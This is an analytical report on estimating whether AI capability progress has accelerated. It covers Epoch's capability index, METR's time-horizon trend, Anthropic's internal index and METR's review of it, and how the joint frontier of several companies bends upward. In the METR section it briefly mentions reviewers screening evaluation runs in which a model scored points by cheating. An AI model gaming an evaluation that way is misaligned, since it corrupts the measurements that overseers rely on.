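The researchers also ran the search on data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study.

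Bayes' rule shows how little such an alarm proves:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

An alarm could multiply the odds of an acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, even if the search never missed a real doubling. That would raise a prior estimate of 20% to at most 40%. The limit would be 64% with the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations and 32% with the highest.

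The rate for real data could be higher or lower, because the simulations assume that all models follow the same trend and are released at a steady pace on average. The real record has long pauses and bursts of releases, and a pause early in the series makes a later stretch look fast.

In the real scores then available, the search found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2 for a detection. Later scores have strengthened the case for an acceleration in 2024. If the break had been a false alarm in a steady trend, the record in June 2026 should have been near 157.

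### What the Bayesian index changes

All three of Epoch's analyses came before November 2026, when Epoch changed how it estimates the ECI. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and allows models to be compared directly.

The original method chose abilities and difficulties to minimise squared errors, and a miss of two percentage points counted the same on every benchmark and at every level. The new model estimates a separate amount of noise, σ, for each benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the expected spread of scores around the prediction μ is

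standard deviation = 2σ·√(μ(1 − μ))

At an expected score of 50% this equals σ, and at 95% it is 0.44σ. A noisy benchmark now has less influence on the index, and an error of a given size counts for more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

The method's main benefit for trend estimates is that their uncertainty can reflect errors in the scores, including errors that several models share. The method produces thousands of sets of plausible values, each with an ability for every model. An analyst can repeat the whole analysis on each set and measure how much the results vary, as Epoch did in September with 500 resampled versions of its index. The December intervals came from resampling the models with their published scores, so they didn't directly include the error in each score.

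Slopes in points per year need care under either method, because the scale is anchored by a fixed 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two models were released 413 days apart, so the average slope between them is 17.7 points a year in every set of values. The speed-up ratio avoids this problem because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. The ratio would also stay the same if the anchors changed, a possibility Epoch AI's *FAQ* leaves open as new models and benchmarks arrive.

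The new intervals still don't include the uncertainty from the analyst's choice of curve shape, data rule and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random a hundred times, and the slope of the frontier mostly stayed within about a fifth of its usual value.

The Bayesian model also introduced a new setting, because its formula can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the choice of upper limit affects the index. The formula for expected scores suggests why. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99% corresponds to an ability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% to 33 points, and 99.99% to 44. The real effect is much smaller than these gaps because other benchmarks also constrain a model's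 estimate. But perfect scores belong mostly to strong recent models, so a different limit would mainly affect the later slope.

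## Which models are tested for the time-horizon trend

Epoch AI can score a model from benchmark results that others have published, but METR has to run its own tests. So a model that METR doesn't test never enters the time-horizon trend, whatever an analyst later decides about records, weights or breakpoints.

### What METR tests and what it skips

METR runs each model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs should take a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first choose the software that gives the model its tools and adjust it on a small separate set of tasks. They often have to restart runs because of breakdowns. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model scored points by cheating. For an open-weight model, METR also needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because most of the tasks are secret,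 keeps no data.

METR has no fixed rule for which models it tests. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

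In mid-2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate. GPT-5.5 is the most important omission because its larger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, set a record on Epoch AI's index.

METR published its result for OpenAI's o3 on the day the model was released, but took 39 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55 for GPT-5.2 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. METR plots each model at its release date, so a delay doesn't move the point, but it leaves the newest part of the series incomplete. At the end of January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had been out for weeks and had no score.

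### From tested models to the fitted line

For the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues mostly used models that METR had already evaluated, and added GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to extend the series back to 2019. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. They could not run GPT-2 in their test software, so they gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks, since the stronger GPT-3 had scored zero there.

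The number of tested models then grew faster than the number in the trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used a version of METR's data with 28 models, 15 of which METR had marked as state of the art. These 15 run from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. METR's trend line uses only such record releases, so the other 13 models do not affect it.

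Omitting a model can affect a trend line fitted to record-setting releases only if that model would have set a record. The size of the effect depends on the model's release date and how far it lies from the line.

### Doubling times and their samples

METR's results have produced several doubling times, each from a different set of models or tasks.

| Source | Models | Tasks | Doubling time, days |
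|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to February 2025 | Original set | 212 |
| March 2025 paper | 2023 to February 2025 | Original set without the shortest tasks | 191 |
| March 2025 paper | 2024 only | Original set | 104 |
| First edition, late 2025 | Since 2023 | Original set | 165 |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2019 | Combined series | 196 |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2023 | Enlarged set | 131 |
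| November 2026 update | Recent frontier models | Much longer tasks added | About 110 |

The 212-day figure has a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

The 212-day and 131-day figures are based on different models, tasks and start dates, so comparing them does not on its own show that progress became 1.6 times as fast.

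New models account for much of the drop from 191 days to 165. Both figures use models released from 2023 onward, but the 165-day figure also includes models released later in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the 191-day figure leaves out tasks that take people less than a minute.

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and different test software. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that had mostly determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so the newest models needed longer ones. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports this drop and a rise in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

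The revision also lowered the estimated horizons of some older models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about 9 minutes to about 4. The average doubling time between that model and Claude Opus 4.5 was 150 days with the original tasks and is about 120 days with the new ones, although the models and their release dates are the same.

Most of the difference between the doubling times of 196 and 131 days comes from starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019. The later start makes progress look 1.5 times as fast, a larger effect than that of the new models or the new tasks. The enlarged task set doesn't cover models before GPT-4, so the combined series keeps their original values and uses the new values from GPT-4 on.

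A later start can shorten the doubling time further. Growth per year is

2^(365/T)

where T is the doubling time in days. At 131 days, horizons grow 6.9-fold a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a growth rate of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of 110 and 230 days.

Even for a single year, estimates of the doubling time depend on the method. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Kwa and colleagues' line through the 2024 models gives 104 days for 2024. The choice of starting point is one likely reason for the difference. The horizon rose from 9 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, which gives a doubling time of 187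 days. A line through only the 2024 models excludes that version of GPT-4 and can start with Claude 3 Opus, which did not set a record.

In news reports of the November 2026 update, Faisal and Newsroom America both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Shortening the doubling time from 131 days (about four months) to 110 is a speed-up of 1.2 times, while shortening it from 212 days (about seven months) to 110 would be 1.9 times.

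### Could selective testing produce the trend?

Critics of the time-horizon chart argue that a rising line is hardly surprising because METR tests mainly models that are likely to set a record, on the kinds of tasks that companies train their models to do. They add that the result depends on few tasks. The original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which most 2025 records fell, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

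METR favours strong models, but it also tests many that don't advance the frontier. Its log for March to November 2025 includes DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, none of which is among the 15 record-setting releases.

Selective testing also can't change when models are released. If METR tested only models that set records, the trend line would always rise, but it would rise slowly if the records came far apart. A steady doubling time requires each record to arrive at about the date the trend predicts. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 had come out a year later with the same time horizon, a line fitted to six of the records since 2023 would show a doubling time of 216 days instead of 172.

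The small number of tasks is a stronger objection, since it makes each horizon imprecise. But an error in one model's horizon affects the six-year trend much less than it affects estimates of a recent acceleration. Horizons doubled about 13 times from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. If the last horizon were too long by a factor of two, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time for the whole period by only 3%, but the doubling time since 2023 by about 11%.

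Other datasets give some support for the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found exponential growth with a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect this is too short, because the benchmark underestimates how long easy problems take, which makes weaker models look worse than they were. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were longer or shorter. These comparisons test the choice of tasks more than the choice of models, because companies and testers concentrate on frontier models everywhere.

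The human completion times are another possible source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain task lengths and people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. An error that grows with task length would still change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

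### A change of pace, or the start of a plateau?

An independent analyst tested METR's record releases for a change of slope. Two joined lines had a lower BIC than a single straight line, even when the analyst repeatedly refitted both with a random fifth of the points left out. The median estimated date for the break was late April 2024. Half of the estimates fell between February and May 2024, but the earliest 5% were before 2023. Epoch AI found a similar date, 8 April 2024, in its own index, but the two results are not fully independent because many of the same models set records in both series.

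Doubling the time horizon may also require a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

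This could create a false acceleration around 2024, when the records were passing through the easy range. It can't easily explain the fast growth afterwards. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the record doubled every 122 days, rising from 39 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, all within the harder part of the scale.

Ge and colleagues questioned whether the growth was exponential at all. They fitted the 15 record releases with an S-shaped curve:

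h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and σ rises from 0 to 1. The constant γ is the ceiling on h, δ₁ sets the steepness and δ₂ sets the timing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half the ceiling, and slows after that. The estimated date of the inflection point, 6 June 2025, had already passed.

The paper's data ended just before a record time horizon that was too high for its curve. Records from before and after the curve's inflection point include Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve was between those values at its inflection point in June 2025, its ceiling was roughly two to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the day after the date on the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

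Part of the problem is that Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm. A 10% error is less than a second for GPT-3 but 14 minutes for GPT-5, so the few newest models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison with METR's exponential unfair, and that they judged both curves on the data used to fit them.

They also proposed a more elaborate statistical model, in which an AI model's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. By November, horizons had reached about a working week and were still doubling every 3.6 months, so the predicted plateau had not appeared. But Ge and colleagues are right that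 very different curves can fit 15 data points almost equally well.

### Refitting the trend

Refitting the trend within one edition of the data shows how much the choice of models matters. The following nine record releases from METR's first edition cover the whole period.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
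| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The next table gives the doubling time from a least-squares line through the logarithms of these horizons. The last row adds seven tested models that did not set records: Claude 3 Opus, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each is assumed to have had half the horizon that the record trend gives for its release date.

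| Models in the fit | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|
| All nine records | 193 |
| Nine records without Claude Opus 4.5 | 199 |
| Six records since 2023 | 172 |
| Six records without GPT-5 | 172 |
| Six records without Claude Opus 4.5 | 185 |
| Six records plus seven weaker models | 191 |

The six records since 2023 give a doubling time of 172 days, close to the 165 days from METR's full data. GPT-5 lies almost exactly on the trend line, so the slope would have been the same if METR had not tested it. Removing the last record lengthens the doubling time by 8%.

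Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 has a larger effect on the estimated acceleration. On the trend line from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon doubles every 221 days. Relative to that trend, the speed-up ratio is 1.28 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.19 without it, so this one model accounts for about a third of the apparent speed-up.

Including the seven weaker models in the fit lengthens the doubling time from 172 days to 191, even though each is assumed to fall below the trend by the same factor of two. Six of the seven came out in 2025, so they lower the recent end of the fitted line. If they had a quarter of the trend's horizon, the doubling time would be 215 days. A pooled fit to METR's results would therefore partly depend on when METR began to test more of the weaker models.

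### Measuring the newest models

The most recent record horizon affects the slope most and is the hardest to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to estimate how long those tasks take people.

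In its March 2026 note, METR recalculated the horizons using only its private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That difference, equal to more than three months of progress, came almost entirely from a few publicly available machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

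The fitted curve can also give a strong model a shorter horizon when it does better on easy tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the change made the curve steeper and moved its 50% point toward shorter tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

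By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about time horizons above 16 hours. If an analyst treats such a horizon as exact, the least reliable measurement strongly influences the slope.

METR included much longer tasks in its November update to address this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work related to AI research and report that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can now complete tasks of about a working week.

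The update also covers work that a computer can't score automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes tasks with checkable answers, and measuring a trend for work that depends on judgment would require testing a separate series of models.

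## Adding unreleased models: Anthropic in 2026

METR and Epoch AI can plot only the models that companies release or let them test, while a company can plot everything it trains. In April 2026 Anthropic published its own capability trend in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that came with the model. Only selected partners could use the model, mainly to find and fix security flaws. By November, Anthropic, METR and outside readers had used successive versions of the same data to calculate speed-up ratios ranging from 1.1 to 4.3.

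A ratio near 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, for example by doubling the pace of progress. Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold, and the slope ratio doesn't show what caused a change in pace. Anthropic therefore uses the ratio as a first screen, because AI is unlikely to be speeding up progress if progress hasn't sped up.

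### Anthropic's version of the index

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ones.

The trend is the running maximum of scores from Anthropic's own models. Each model's score comes from its best combination of thinking and effort settings. Luck therefore inflates recent scores slightly, because newer models have several settings and Claude 3 Opus had only one. If five settings were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the best score would be about one point too high, with the 1.8-point error assumed earlier.

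Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide error range. Anthropic estimated the error ranges by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It said the choice of benchmarks was its greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

The card showed the scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's analysis, had to read the values off it. The analysis also points out an error in the scale. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the April plot set the second at 130 points, whereas Epoch sets the first at 130. Anthropic corrected this in its next card, for Claude Opus 4.7. The correction probably explains much of why the slope up to Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 15.7 points a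 year in the first card to 13.6 in the second, but it doesn't affect the ratio.

### Two breakpoints in April

Anthropic fitted two lines and tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table compares two of these breakpoints. The last two columns are calculated from the models' release dates.

| Break at | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio | Days to Mythos Preview | Rise of the late line |
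|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 134 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 61 | 11.3 |

Both late lines rise by about 11 points, but when the break moves by one model, the rise takes less than half as long. The ratio therefore increases from just under 2 to more than 4.

With the later break, the late slope depends on a single new model. If two scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the slope between them has a standard error of

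σ·√2 / T

where T is the time between them in years. The next table assumes an error of 2 points in each score.

| Time between the models | Standard error of the slope, points a year |
|---|---|
| 61 days | 16.9 |
| 134 days | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 1.4 |

At 61 days, the standard error is larger than the whole early slope.

The estimate depends as much on a model's date as on its score. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days earlier with the same score, the late slope would have been 133 points a year and the ratio 8.4. An announcement 30 days later would have given 45 points a year and a ratio of 2.9. Anthropic's staff had used the model for weeks before the announcement, so dating it earlier would have been defensible.

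Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and called the ratio relatively stable under these changes. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. However, it concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method, and said it did not know whether the new slope would last.

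Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and was much closer to the old trend. It scored about 1 point above the trend, according to its system card, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. An analyst who followed only Opus models would therefore have seen no break from the trend in April. The trend includes only models that beat Anthropic's previous best, so Opus 4.7 was left out and the ratio stayed the same.

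### From the later cards to METR's estimate

Later models added data points to the late slope and extended the period it covered. Mowshowitz reports that the ratio was about 1.7 by the time of Claude Haiku 5.5's system card.

METR then examined the question from inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's data independently but did not independently measure its models.

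When METR included newer unreleased models, it estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of data and method.

The low end of that range is well below the confidence interval, so the interval doesn't fully account for the uncertainty from the choice of analysis. An acceleration of 1.5 means that Anthropic made as much progress in the last year as it previously made in 18 months. At 1.1, the equivalent is little more than 13 months, which would be hard to distinguish from no change.

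METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than the AECI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

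One reason METR gives for a possible overestimate is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. That would raise the ratio, just as GPT-4's long lead does in Epoch AI's estimates.

Models also now score near the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an error of one percentage point in a model's score changes its estimated ability by about 0.2 points if the score is 50%, but by about 1 point if it is 95%. The newest models therefore have the least precise ability estimates, and they affect the late slope most.

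### What caused the bend

In April, Anthropic argued that AI assistance had not doubled its pace of progress. The people behind the advances it could identify said in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Staff who used Mythos Preview reported being about four times as productive as without AI, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, because research also needs computing power. It added that the slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, and that any contribution from Mythos Preview would show up in later ones.

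Seven months later, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain about this figure. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, which is compatible with Anthropic's account. The two judgements concern different parts of the same steep trend line, and a single slope fitted from October 2025 onward averages over both.

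### Dating an unreleased model

An unreleased model has no public release date, so it has several possible dates, such as the end of its main training run, the end of later training or the day staff began to use it.

According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR's appendix lists four unreleased models and when Anthropic finished training each: "Unreleased 2022" in 2022, Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 has an AECI of 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1.

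None of the four unreleased models dates from METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. The early slope therefore uses only models that Anthropic chose to release, while the late slope also includes models straight from training.

Adding unreleased models could make progress look faster if the plot shows released models at their release dates and unreleased ones at the end of training. A shrinking release lag would have the same effect. Suppose the lag is two months and the frontier on the plot rises 29 points in a year, from a released model to an unreleased one. About 4 of those points come from the change in dating. True progress would be 25 points a year, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid the problem.

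A training period that spans two months also makes a model's date uncertain. If Model 4 should be plotted a month later, a slope of 29 points per year, measured over one year, falls to about 27.

Leaving out unreleased models also has a drawback, because the trend then omits their gains until Anthropic releases them or something better. Model 4, for example, scored 4.1 points more than Opus 5.5, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace or 14 weeks at the old one.

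### Two checkpoints of one model

Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's graph as two public models. dprkay thinks the models in each pair are different checkpoints of the same pre-trained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

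If that is right, each pair provides less information than two separately trained models, because the two checkpoints share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

Suppose an analyst fits a line to the scores of five models released three months apart, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The slope then has a standard error of 2.5 points a year. If the analyst adds a second checkpoint of the last model, and its score is off by the same amount in the same direction, ordinary regression gives a standard error of 2.2, because it assumes the two errors are independent. The real standard error rises to 2.6, because the last model's error now counts twice.

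The analyst can avoid this by keeping one checkpoint per pre-trained model or by weighting each pair as a single point. When resampling to estimate uncertainty, the analyst should keep or drop both checkpoints in a pair together.

### A jump or a steeper slope

As with reasoning models in 2024, the bend at Mythos Preview could be a one-off jump or a lasting change of slope. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone can be read as a jump followed by a return to the old pace, although he was always sceptical of that reading. He says the unreleased models rule it out.

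The newer models are useful because the gap between the two readings grows with time. METR's ratio of 1.9 and a late slope of 29 points a year imply an early slope of about 15. Two months after a jump, scores at the old and new paces would differ by 2.3 points, about as much as the error in one score. After six months, they would differ by 6.9 points. The models that Anthropic trained between July and October therefore provide much better evidence about the shape of the trend than those from the spring.

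dprkay was concerned that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph in several ways. One version had no lines at all, and others showed only the public models, only the largest model family at each date (first Opus, then Mythos) or only Opus.

The version with the largest family tests whether the jump came from model size. Anthropic introduced Mythos as a family above Opus, so the company's best model was larger as well as newer. Moving to a larger family can raise the record once without speeding up later progress. dprkay also assumes that Model 4 is a Mythos model, mostly because of its timing and high score.

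dprkay then fitted new lines that allow both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. Without the Sonnet models, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. AI help should take time to affect new models, since researchers have to learn to use it and training takes months. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. Mythos Preview was about 6 points above the old trend. Subtracting those 6 points from the yearly gain of 29 leaves 23, about 1.5 times the early slope. By this estimate, the jump accounts for somewhat less than half of the apparent acceleration.

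The acceleration also remains when the Mythos models are left out. The recent slope is then 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for Mythos models. The two lines can't both continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the outputs of Mythos models, a technique called distillation. That would make the Opus slope a poor guide to future progress. dprkay considers distillation only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

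METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a much larger training run could still explain why Mythos Preview stands out from the models around it. This could happen if Anthropic's training compute grew steadily up to Mythos Preview while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less compute than that trend would predict. dprkay raises this possibility but had no compute figures to test it.

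The next table shows how the ratio changed with the data and the shape of the line.

| Source | Data or method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card | Break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Mythos Preview card | Break at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | More models after the break | About 1.7 |
| METR | Newer unreleased models added | 1.9 |
| dprkay | Jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay | Same, with the new slope delayed | 1.69 |

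The choice of breakpoint had by far the largest effect in April, when the late line had only two or three models. By November, allowing a jump changed the ratio more than adding the newest unreleased models did. Including other companies' models changed it even more, lowering METR's estimate to 1.4.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that a break in Anthropic's trend in late 2025 is also visible in the ordinary ECI, so detecting it doesn't require unreleased models. Unreleased models matter more for deciding whether the faster pace has lasted.

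dprkay's own view is that Anthropic is now improving about twice as fast as before, but that the figure was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. The same post allows that the pattern could be noise, because the error ranges are very large.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability a given amount of computing power produces), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

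The AECI graph remained public, so readers can refit the lines, move the break or drop a family of models, as dprkay did. Because most of the benchmarks and results are internal, readers can't recalculate the scores or test the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic named in April as the greatest uncertainty. They also can't check whether the redacted measures support 1.3, 2 or 3.

The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful in the dispute over shape. Algorithmic progress should have continued at its old rate in spring 2026 if Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, but should have become faster if research had sped up. The redacted evidence may not settle the dispute, though, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

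METR disclosed two potential conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how much a redaction can change a reader's impression. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*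 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

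## One company's trend and the industry's

METR's estimate of 1.9 is for Anthropic alone. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Both estimates could be right, because a company can speed up without making the industry's frontier rise any faster. The frontier can also speed up even if no single company does.

### Why a joint frontier bends upward

Suppose company A starts at 100 points and gains 10 a year, while company B starts at 92 and gains 15. B catches up when

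100 + 10t = 92 + 15t

which gives t = 1.6 years and a score of 116. Until then A has the best model and the joint frontier rises by 10 points a year. Afterwards B has it and the frontier rises by 15. An analyst who plots only the best model finds a speed-up ratio of 1.5, although both companies kept a constant pace.

With more companies, the frontier is

M(t) = max (aᵢ + bᵢ·t)

where aᵢ is company i's starting score and bᵢ is its yearly gain. A company can overtake the leader only if it is improving faster, so every change of leader makes M steeper. With many companies the bends lie close together and can look like a smooth acceleration. The effect has a limit, because M can never rise faster than the fastest company. Once that company leads, the bending stops.

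Something similar happens to revenue, where the total is a sum instead of a maximum. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the apparent acceleration in the leading companies' revenue to Anthropic, and suggests that Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI. If a company with revenue of 90 doubles every year and one with revenue of 10 grows fivefold every year, their total revenue grows by 130% in the first year and 165% in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of it.

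Todd's caveat applies to capabilities too. A company that is behind can copy methods the leader has already shown to work. If B gains 15 points a year only because it is catching up, it may slow to 10 when it draws level, in which case the joint frontier's slope won't change.

### Three companies' records

The next table applies this to Epoch AI's September data. It shows how much each company's best public score rose from one 31 July to the next.

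| Best score from | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Anthropic | 10.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Google | 12.5 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Any company | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Any company except OpenAI | 10.5 | 16.9 | 15.6 |

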